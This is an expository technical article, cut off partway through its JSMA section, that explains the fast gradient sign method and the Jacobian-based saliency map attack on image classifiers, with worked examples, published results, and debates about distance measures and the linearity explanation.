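# The fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack on image classifiers

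## Classifiers, gradients and ways to measure a changed image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) are two early algorithms for making such inputs from ordinary images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes every pixel slightly in a single step. JSMA, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, takes many steps and makes large changes to a few pixels. Later researchers have compared the two attacks by how often they succeed, how fast they run and how much they change the image. Comparing the amount of change is difficult because there are several reasonable ways to measure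 it, and which attack makes the smaller change depends on the measure.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h rows and w columns becomes a vector x with h × w entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, and each image is 28 × 28 pixels, represented as a vector of 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a typical network for ImageNet, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values per image.

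The classifier computes one raw score per class from this vector. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Multiplying the logits by ten, to 50, 30 and 0, leaves the label the same but raises the first probability to 1 to eight decimal places. A small change to a pixel can still change those logits while barely changing the probabilities, so it can matter a good deal whether an attack works from the logits or from the softmax outputs.

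Training uses a loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on one image x as a single number. Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is.

### Gradients with respect to the image

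A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that could change. During training, the algorithm holds the image fixed, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the derivative of the same loss with respect to every pixel, and then changes the image. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, also computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

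For an MNIST image, the input gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel. If the entry for some pixel is 0.2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.002. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, because the gradient itself changes with the image. FGSM computes the gradient once and keeps only the sign of each entry. JSMA uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel. For a digit, the Jacobian has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, and JSMA recomputes it after each change to the image.

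Papernot and colleagues use a toy network, trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, to show why such derivatives help. At the input (1, 0.37) the network's output is 0.11, close to "false". At (1, 0.43) it is 0.95, close to "true". The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike between those two points and is small when either input is near 0, so an attacker who can compute it can tell where a small change to that input will greatly alter the output and where it will have little effect.

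All of this assumes that the attacker has the network's architecture and trained weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. Neither attack needs the training images. Real attackers may have less than full access, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, still consider it a realistic assumption, because someone with black-box access can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the results against the original. Assuming full access also makes for a stricter test, because a network that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, while the converse does not hold.

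An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. FGSM can be used for either, by raising the loss for the correct label or lowering it for the chosen wrong one. The original JSMA is targeted. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels for a digit and any of 999 for an ImageNet photograph, though some of these are hardly mistakes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Siberian husky classified as an Alaskan malamute. In targeted attacks, some labels are harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner attack each image with three choices of target: a random wrong label, the easiest one to reach, and the hardest.

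### Four distances

Write δ for the changed image minus the original, a vector with n entries. Four distances are in common use:

- L0 = the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

FGSM limits the L∞ distance between the original and changed images, because its one setting, ε, is the most that any pixel's value may change. JSMA counts the pixels it changes, which is the L0 distance.

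We can compare two changes to a 784-pixel image. The first moves every pixel by 0.25, the ε that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. The second moves 32 pixels by 1, from black to white. Those pixels are about 4% of the image, close to the average that Papernot and colleagues report for JSMA. Clipping, described below, explains the third row of the table.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
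| Every pixel by 0.25 | 784 | 196 | 7.0 | 0.25 |
| 32 pixels by 1 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.25, half of them blocked by clipping | 392 | 98 | 4.9 | 0.25 |

The 32-pixel change is smaller than the change to every pixel under L0, L1 and L2, but four times as large under L∞. The L2 ranking is easily reversed, since the two changes tie at an ε just above 0.20 and the change to every pixel is smaller below that. Under L1 they tie at an ε of about 0.04. Under L0 they never tie, because a change to every pixel counts as 784 however faint it is. Which attack changes the image less therefore depends on the distance used, and each attack makes the smaller change under the distance it was designed around.

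Clipping complicates these measurements. A valid image has all its values between 0 and 1, so an attack has to cut off anything outside that range. This matters a great deal on MNIST, whose images Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary. Suppose every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient pushes half of them out of range. Those 392 pixels do not change, which halves L0 and L1 and lowers L2 from 7.0 to about 4.9, while L∞ stays at 0.25. The attack on every pixel now has a smaller L2 than the 32-pixel change, although ε is the same. Clipping can shrink the sparse change as well, since a grey pixel at 0.6 can rise only by 0.4. Calculating an average L2 from ε alone therefore overstates it.

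*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into a uniform grey, which leaves a classifier no better option than guessing. The paper also reports that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9. An L2 of 7.0 is not small by comparison, although people can usually still read a digit with that much change spread over it. Photographs tolerate less change, since the paper reports that noise with an L∞ of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

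The distances also can't be compared directly across datasets. If every value moves by 8/255, a common budget for photographs, L2 is about 0.9 on an MNIST digit and about 16 on an Inception v3 input, because the Inception input has more values. L0 is ambiguous for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, whereas JSMA counts each colour separately, so JSMA's count can be up to three times as large for the same altered image.

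None of the four measures accurately models what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. The main reasons to use them are that they are well defined and easy to compute.

### Success at a fixed size, and size at success

FGSM is a fixed-budget attack. The attacker picks ε, takes the step and checks the label. Its natural measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that produce the required wrong label, which means little unless ε is also reported. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that works on each image, so its natural measure is the mean or median size of those changes. JSMA has features of both. It stops as soon as the target label appears, so the size of the change varies from image to image, but it doesn't then look for a smaller one, and it fails if it reaches a preset limit on the number of changed pixels first.

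Fixed-budget success rates and median distances can both be read from one curve. Let d(x) be the size of the successful change that an attack finds on image x, or infinity if it finds none, following *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). The success rate at ε is the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε. Plotted against ε, this share forms a curve that rises from left to right. A fixed-budget report gives the curve's height at one value of ε, and a median gives the ε at which the curve crosses 50%. Cinà and colleagues complain that readers cannot rank two attacks when one paper reports a height and another a median. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses both measures in a single table, with network accuracy for L∞ attacks and median distances for the other three norms.

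An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. Some researchers attack only the images that the network already labels correctly. Others include every image, so the network's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks with a change of size zero. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner trained is right 80% of the time, so by the second method an untargeted attack on it has a 20% success rate before any image is changed.

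### Averages over successes alone

When an attack fails on an image, there is no successful change to measure, so researchers commonly average the size of the change over only the images where the attack succeeded. This can make a worse attack look better.

In an invented example with ten images, attack A succeeds on all of them, with changes of size 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.0. Attack B succeeds only on the first four images, with changes of size 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. B is worse on every image, but its average is 2.0, a third lower than A's, because the average leaves out the six images that would have needed large changes. The median over successes is misleading in the same way, at 3.0 for A and 2.0 for B.

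The effect appears in Carlini and Wagner's published results on MNIST, where they tried several objectives, the quantities that an attack's search minimizes. With one objective built on the softmax outputs, the attack succeeds 80% of the time for the easiest target label, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. The average L2 falls from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93 across the same cases, which makes harder targets appear to need smaller changes. The same objective built on the logits always succeeds, and its average L2 rises with difficulty as expected, from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03.

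In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) attacked an MNIST network before and after adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. FGSM succeeded on 89% of images before the training, with an average L2 of 5.02, and on 15% afterwards, with an average of 4.53. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the training had made the network slightly easier to fool. Iterative gradient sign, which repeats FGSM in small steps and recomputes the gradient each time, succeeded on every image both before and after the training, and its average L2 rose from 2.69 to 3.48.

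Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conditional average and also plot success against size. Measuring size only over successful changes is still normal. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, gives median sizes over successful changes next to success rates over all correctly classified images. This is fine as long as readers consider the two figures together and nobody compares the sizes of two attacks whose success rates are far apart.

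Better comparisons account for failures. One way is to compare attacks only on images where both succeed. For attacks with no limit on size, Carlini and colleagues suggest stating a threshold and counting any larger change as a failure. In the invented case, a threshold of 3 gives A a success rate of 60% and B 40%, which is the right order. Reporting the whole curve of success rate against threshold is best, because the order can change along it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under L2 attack and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places when ε changed.

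Even a complete curve depends on both the attack and the network. The smallest change that fools a network can be no larger than one an attack has already found, so a measured distance is an upper bound on the true one, and a poor attack gives a loose bound. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack gave a median distance of 3.24 on an adversarially trained MNIST network, while the newer attack in that paper gave 1.15 on the same network. In some networks, gradient masking widens the gap between the measured and true distances, because the gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples remain nearby. FGSM then fails, and its success rate drops just as it would if the network had become robust.

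## The fast gradient sign method on digits and small photographs

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels, finds the best attack on that simplified loss, and applies the result to the real network. How well this works depends on how closely the linear approximation matches the real loss over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the match was close, and they based a general explanation of adversarial examples on that idea.

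### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that gᵢ is the derivative for pixel i. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make the sum of products as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Since each product involves a single pixel, the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. A pixel with a derivative of exactly zero adds nothing whichever way it moves, so FGSM leaves it alone. Together these choices give the attack:

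x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient g, and the sign function replaces each entry with 1, −1 or 0. The predicted increase in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of g. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because the L∞ distance is the same whether one pixel moves by ε or all of them do.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t and steps downhill:

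x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried single steps towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, starting from random noise instead of photographs. One step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They warned that the rate might fall with more classes, because a step that raises the score of one class can also raise another's. Photographs are probably harder to start from than noise, because the step has to overcome the confident label the network already gives them.

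Either form takes one forward and one backward pass, with no search, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on ε. The earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues solved a constrained optimisation problem for every image, which made it too slow to use routinely during training. The iterative gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass for each of its small steps.

### A step on four pixels

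If a four-pixel image has the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and ε is 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The predicted gain is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.12.

An attacker might instead follow the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1. That change is (0.1, −0.04, 0.02, −0.08), and it gains only 0.092 because three of the four pixels change by less than the limit allows.

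Under an L2 limit, a change along the gradient gains more than FGSM's change. FGSM's change has an L2 length of 0.2, and a change of the same length along the gradient gains 0.136. It does this by moving the first pixel by 0.147, more than the L∞ limit allows.

An L0 limit of one lets the attacker change a single pixel by any amount within the valid range. If all four pixels start at 0.5, each can move by 0.5 in the favourable direction, for gains of 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. The attacker picks the first pixel and turns it white. If the first pixel had started at 0.9, it could have risen by only 0.1, for a gain of 0.05, and the attacker would have picked the fourth pixel instead.

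| Limit | Best change under the linear estimate | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.12 |
| L2 of 0.2 | (0.147, −0.059, 0.029, −0.118) | 0.136 |
| L0 of 1, all pixels at 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The gains in the table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the limits aren't equivalent. The single-pixel change moves its pixel five times as far as FGSM can move any pixel, and the linear estimate is less reliable over that distance. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a limit of ε on the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change allows a gain of ε times the gradient's L1 norm, its L2 norm or its largest entry, respectively.

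The derivation still holds when the FGSM image is clipped, though the gain is smaller than the formula predicts. If a pixel can move only 0.03 before it reaches white, the best change is 0.03, which is what clipping produces. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a reference implementation in which clipping is optional, so two researchers who report FGSM at the same ε may have used different images. The report's printed formula for FGSM also leaves out the sign function. Following it literally would move the four pixels by (0.05, −0.02, 0.01, −0.04), for a gain of 0.046.

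An attack can raise the loss without changing the label. If the loss stays below 0.69, the correct class still has a probability above one half, so the classifier still chooses it. An image that starts with a loss of 0.13 and gains 0.12 therefore keeps its label. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one other class must have a higher one. If the image had 784 pixels with the same average derivative of 0.3, the predicted gain would be 23.5, far more than the attack needs.

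### What one step did to trained classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier. The simplest was a softmax classifier without hidden layers, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. Logistic regression is its two-class equivalent. They also attacked maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre.

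| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| RBF network, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
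| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression result is the easiest to interpret. The classifier computes a score w·x + b from its weights w and chooses between 3 and 7 by the sign of the score. Its gradient points along w or directly away from it, so FGSM adds the same pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7. Before clipping, this moves the score towards the wrong side by exactly ε times the L1 norm of w, and no other change of at most ε per pixel can move it further. The label flips if the original score was closer to zero than that. The rise in error from 1.6% to 99% is therefore the worst that any attack could do at ε = 0.25, and the classifier has almost no robustness to changes of that size.

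This guarantee doesn't hold for a network with a hidden layer, so the error under FGSM is only a lower bound on the error under the best possible attack. The maxout network's error rate of 89.4% may be lower than the softmax classifier's 99.9% only because a single step missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 10.6% of images. The maxout network was also far more confident in its wrong answers.

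Goodfellow and colleagues used the ensemble to test whether averaging twelve networks would remove the problem, as it might if each network had its own quirks. It did not, and the ensemble's error was still 87.9% when they aimed the attack at only one of the twelve. They also attacked a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, and it mislabelled 97.5% of the images.

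Goodfellow and colleagues defend an ε of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes that leave the two distinguishable, and that people can easily read the attacked digits. Their ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is on a different scale, because their preprocessing gave the data a standard deviation of about 0.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a standard deviation of about 0.2 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, an ε of 0.1 would correspond to roughly 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. This rough conversion suggests that the photographs needed a much smaller change than the digits for a similar error rate.

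The smallest change was to an ImageNet photograph. With ε = 0.007, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave the photograph. On GoogLeNet's input scale, this ε corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that a nearly invisible change can alter the label, but a single example gives no success rate for ImageNet.

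### Why tiny changes might add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that the networks' extreme nonlinearity creates tiny pockets of adversarial examples, scattered densely through the space of images.

Their argument begins with one weighted sum. If η is the change to the image, then

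w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

With η = ε sign(w), every product in w·η is positive. If the image has n pixels and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the weighted sum rises by εmn. The effect of the change therefore grows with n, even though its L∞ size stays at ε.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the weights on a digit's 784 pixels have an average magnitude of 0.05. At ε = 0.25, the weighted sum rises by 9.8. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255 raises the sum by 10.5. An 8-bit camera discards differences smaller than 1/255, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to them, but they still change a weighted sum.

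Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. If all weights have magnitude m and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the sum typically changes by εm√n. FGSM's effect is √n times larger, which is 28 times for a digit and about 518 times for the Inception input. This explains how a classifier can perform well on noisy images and still fail under FGSM.

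Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the reasoning for a weighted sum extends to deep networks because engineers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. They also took one MNIST image of a 4, varied ε along the FGSM direction, and plotted the logits of a maxout network. The logits followed straight segments, and the network gave wrong labels over wide ranges of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets of the input space, at least for this image and direction.

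Agreement between classifiers gave Goodfellow and colleagues further evidence. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and passed them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. On images that the maxout network also got wrong, 84.6% of the softmax classifier's mistakes matched the maxout network's label, compared with 54.3% of the RBF network's. Since the softmax classifier is linear up to its logits, the high agreement suggests that the maxout network's mistakes are partly those of a linear model. The RBF network's confidence also supports the argument. It averaged 60.6% on ordinary digits but only 1.2% on mistakes under attack, as one would expect from units whose response fades with distance. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried, which could resist the attack, still had high error after training.

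### Whether more pixels make the problem worse

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the argument accounts for only one of the two terms in the sum. The term w·η grows with the number of pixels, but so can w·x, the classifier's score for the original image. If both grow at the same rate, adding pixels gives the attack no relative advantage.

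They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version. To fool each classifier on 99% of the test digits, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was nearly the same, about 0.16, even though the large images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

They also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the noise and equal weight to every pixel on the right. Changing an image's label therefore requires shifting the right half past grey towards the other colour, which people can see too. The classifier has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are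 not enough to create adversarial examples.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the original approach but correct how fast vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. Engineers usually initialise a unit that has n inputs with weights of typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that its output stays the same size as n increases. A sign step then changes the output by an amount proportional to εn/√n = ε√n. Vulnerability therefore increases with the square root of the number of pixels, and they prove this for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks.

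These two accounts are compatible because they assume different relations between the weights and the image. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so most of the terms in w·x cancel and the score grows only as √n. The effect of a sign step grows as n, so its advantage increases with n. Tanay and Griffin's trained weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Because these weights align with real digits, the ordinary score also grows as n and the advantage disappears. Deep networks could fall anywhere between these two cases, so experiments are needed to find out where.

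Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. Even after the usual training, the L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Training against attacks weakened this dependence on image size, and strong enough training of this kind removed it, so larger images do not inevitably make a classifier more vulnerable.

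Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, shrank high-resolution images instead of enlarging small ones, so their larger images contained real extra detail. They trained 192 networks on three datasets at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and attacked them with many small gradient steps under an L2 measure. As image size increased, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate against the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on a set of AI-generated images. The √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall, because the number of pixels grew 39-fold and the mean squared change is proportional to ε². The measured falls were smaller, perhaps because most of these networks had some training against attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes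 the trend.

### How straight the path is

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes exactly how the network behaves between the original image and its FGSM version, which the experiments above did not cover. A ReLU network is affine (linear plus a constant) as long as none of its units switches on or off. The algorithm finds every point on the straight line between two images where a unit switches. These points divide the line into segments on which the network is affine.

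Sotoudeh and Thakur found many segments on the line between an image and its adversarial version, whereas there would be only one if both lay in the same linear region. They then compared the number of segments per unit of distance in the FGSM direction with the number in random directions, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of the two sets of results, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. FGSM directions therefore tend to cross more linear regions than random ones, although about a quarter of the lines did not. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

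However, they concede that this assumption is stronger than the argument needs. A path can cross many regions and stay nearly straight if the slope barely changes at each crossing. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the segments along the path. The average error was above 250%, so the gradient changes a great deal.

The 250% error rules out a roughly constant gradient, but the FGSM prediction could still hold because it depends only on the slope of the loss in the direction of the step, which may stay roughly constant. The four-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) has a slope of 1.2 along the signs (+, −, +, −). Suppose that halfway along the step the gradient has become (1.5, 0.8, −0.7, −1.0). Two of the entries have changed sign, and the difference between the two gradients is 255% as long as the original. The slope along the step is still 1.0, so an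 attacker would get nearly the increase in loss predicted from the first gradient.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove a result that needs only this weaker kind of linearity. For fully connected networks with random weights, they show that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, while the step becomes vanishingly small relative to the image. Their proof shows that the network is approximately linear along the gradient direction, without requiring it to be linear everywhere nearby. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) had already found that, for n inputs, a step of about 1/√n of the image's length is enough, which is 3.6% for 784 inputs.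 Both results concern untrained networks and use the gradient itself under an L2 measure instead of its sign.

For trained networks, the size of ε seems to matter. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, a fiftieth of the relative change Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on MNIST. At that size, the average norm of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, however they had trained it. The same was true when the attack took repeated gradient steps, so the linear term evidently dominates over such short distances.

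Over longer distances, the loss often does not behave linearly. If it were exactly linear within the allowed range, FGSM would already reach the maximum, and recomputing the gradient after smaller steps could not improve on it. Iterative attacks usually do better than FGSM. For example, iterative gradient sign fooled the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues attacked even on the images where FGSM had failed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats this advantage as a serious difficulty for the linear theory.

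The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has held up worst. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear segments over the same distance, so the robust networks were more linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also cites evidence that less linear classifiers are not more robust, but accepts that FGSM's success gives the linear explanation some support. A linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack, so steep slopes are a more plausible cause of vulnerability than linearity itself. Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training produces such steep slopes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report no consensus on the mechanism and propose that networks become vulnerable by storing more features than they have separate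 dimensions for.

The argument from many small changes still holds despite these objections. Each pixel contributes ε|gᵢ| to the predicted gain, and these contributions add up, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out. The prediction is exact for logistic regression and accurate for deep networks at small ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it is still good enough for the attack to make a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, but the gradient at the starting image no longer identifies the most damaging change within the limit.

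## The saliency map attack on a digit classifier

Altering as few pixels as possible requires a harder search than FGSM does, because there are roughly 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels from a 784-pixel image of a digit. JSMA avoids most of that search by choosing two pixels at a time, turning both fully white, and recomputing the derivatives before choosing the next pair.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, then a hidden layer of 500 units and ten outputs. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

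### One round of the attack

The attacker supplies a digit, a target label t and a cap on the number of changed pixels. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search.
3. Set both pixels of the highest-scoring pair to 1, which is white.
4. Remove those two pixels from the search.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the attack has reached the cap, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise start another round.

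Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian layer by layer, starting from the first. Each hidden unit applies an activation function f to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the derivative of the unit's output with respect to pixel i is the slope of f at that sum, multiplied by the sum of the previous layer's derivatives with the same weights. Repeating this for each layer gives the derivatives of the ten outputs. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, instead uses backpropagation, which produces the same 7,840 derivatives with one backward pass per class.

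The cap is a percentage Υ of the image's 784 pixels. Each round changes two pixels, so the attack can run for at most ⌊784 × Υ / 200⌋ rounds. The main experiment used a cap of 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds and changes to at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

The published pseudocode starts with all 784 pixels in the search, including those that are already white. If one of the two pixels chosen in a round is already white, only the other changes. CleverHans removes white pixels from the search at the start, so two implementations of JSMA may need different numbers of rounds for the same digit.

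The general form of the algorithm adds an amount θ to each chosen pixel. Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1 after finding that smaller steps altered more pixels. As Carlini and Wagner point out, this setting also leaves every changed pixel at a value an 8-bit image file can store, but it changes each pixel more. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, measured this trade-off with a variant that can brighten or darken pixels and accepts any wrong label. With steps of 1, it changed 14.9 pixels of an MNIST digit on average, with an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels, with an L2 distance of 1.71, and its success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%.

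### Scoring one pixel, then two

For each pixel i, JSMA needs two numbers from the Jacobian. Write aᵢ for the derivative of the target class's output, and bᵢ for the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. A useful pixel has a positive aᵢ and a negative bᵢ, so that brightening it helps the target and hurts the rest. The single-pixel saliency map is:

- S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0
- S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

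Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels met both conditions, so they score pairs of pixels instead. For pixels p and q, let α = a_p + a_q and β = b_p + b_q. A pair qualifies if α > 0 and β < 0, and its score is −αβ.

They give an example in which neither pixel would qualify alone:

| | Target derivative | Sum of other derivatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other outputs rise |
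| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target output falls |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Changing pixel p sharply raises the target class's output but also very slightly raises the others. Changing pixel q slightly lowers the target's output and sharply lowers the others. Together the two pixels satisfy both conditions, and their score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

The attack has to score 306,936 pairs of pixels in the first round. Groups of three might make still more pixels usable, but a digit has about 80 million such groups. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, found that choosing two pixels at a time gave better results than choosing one in a modified version of JSMA, although each round took longer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, report that the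 standard attack runs out of memory on ImageNet.

Even a search over pairs of pixels may find none that qualify. The pseudocode doesn't cover this case. In Wiyatno and Xu's variant, the search then ends and the attack fails before reaching its cap.

### Logits or softmax outputs

The derivatives can come from the logits or from the softmax outputs. Papernot and colleagues write their formulas for the network's output but compute the derivatives from the logits. They argue that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate, and they report better results without it. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. (Wiyatno and Xu use a plus or minus sign in the same position to mean brightening or darkening, so their "JSMA-Z" is a darkening attack.)

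The choice changes the algorithm more than it might seem to. Softmax outputs add up to 1 for every image:

F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F₁₀(x) = 1

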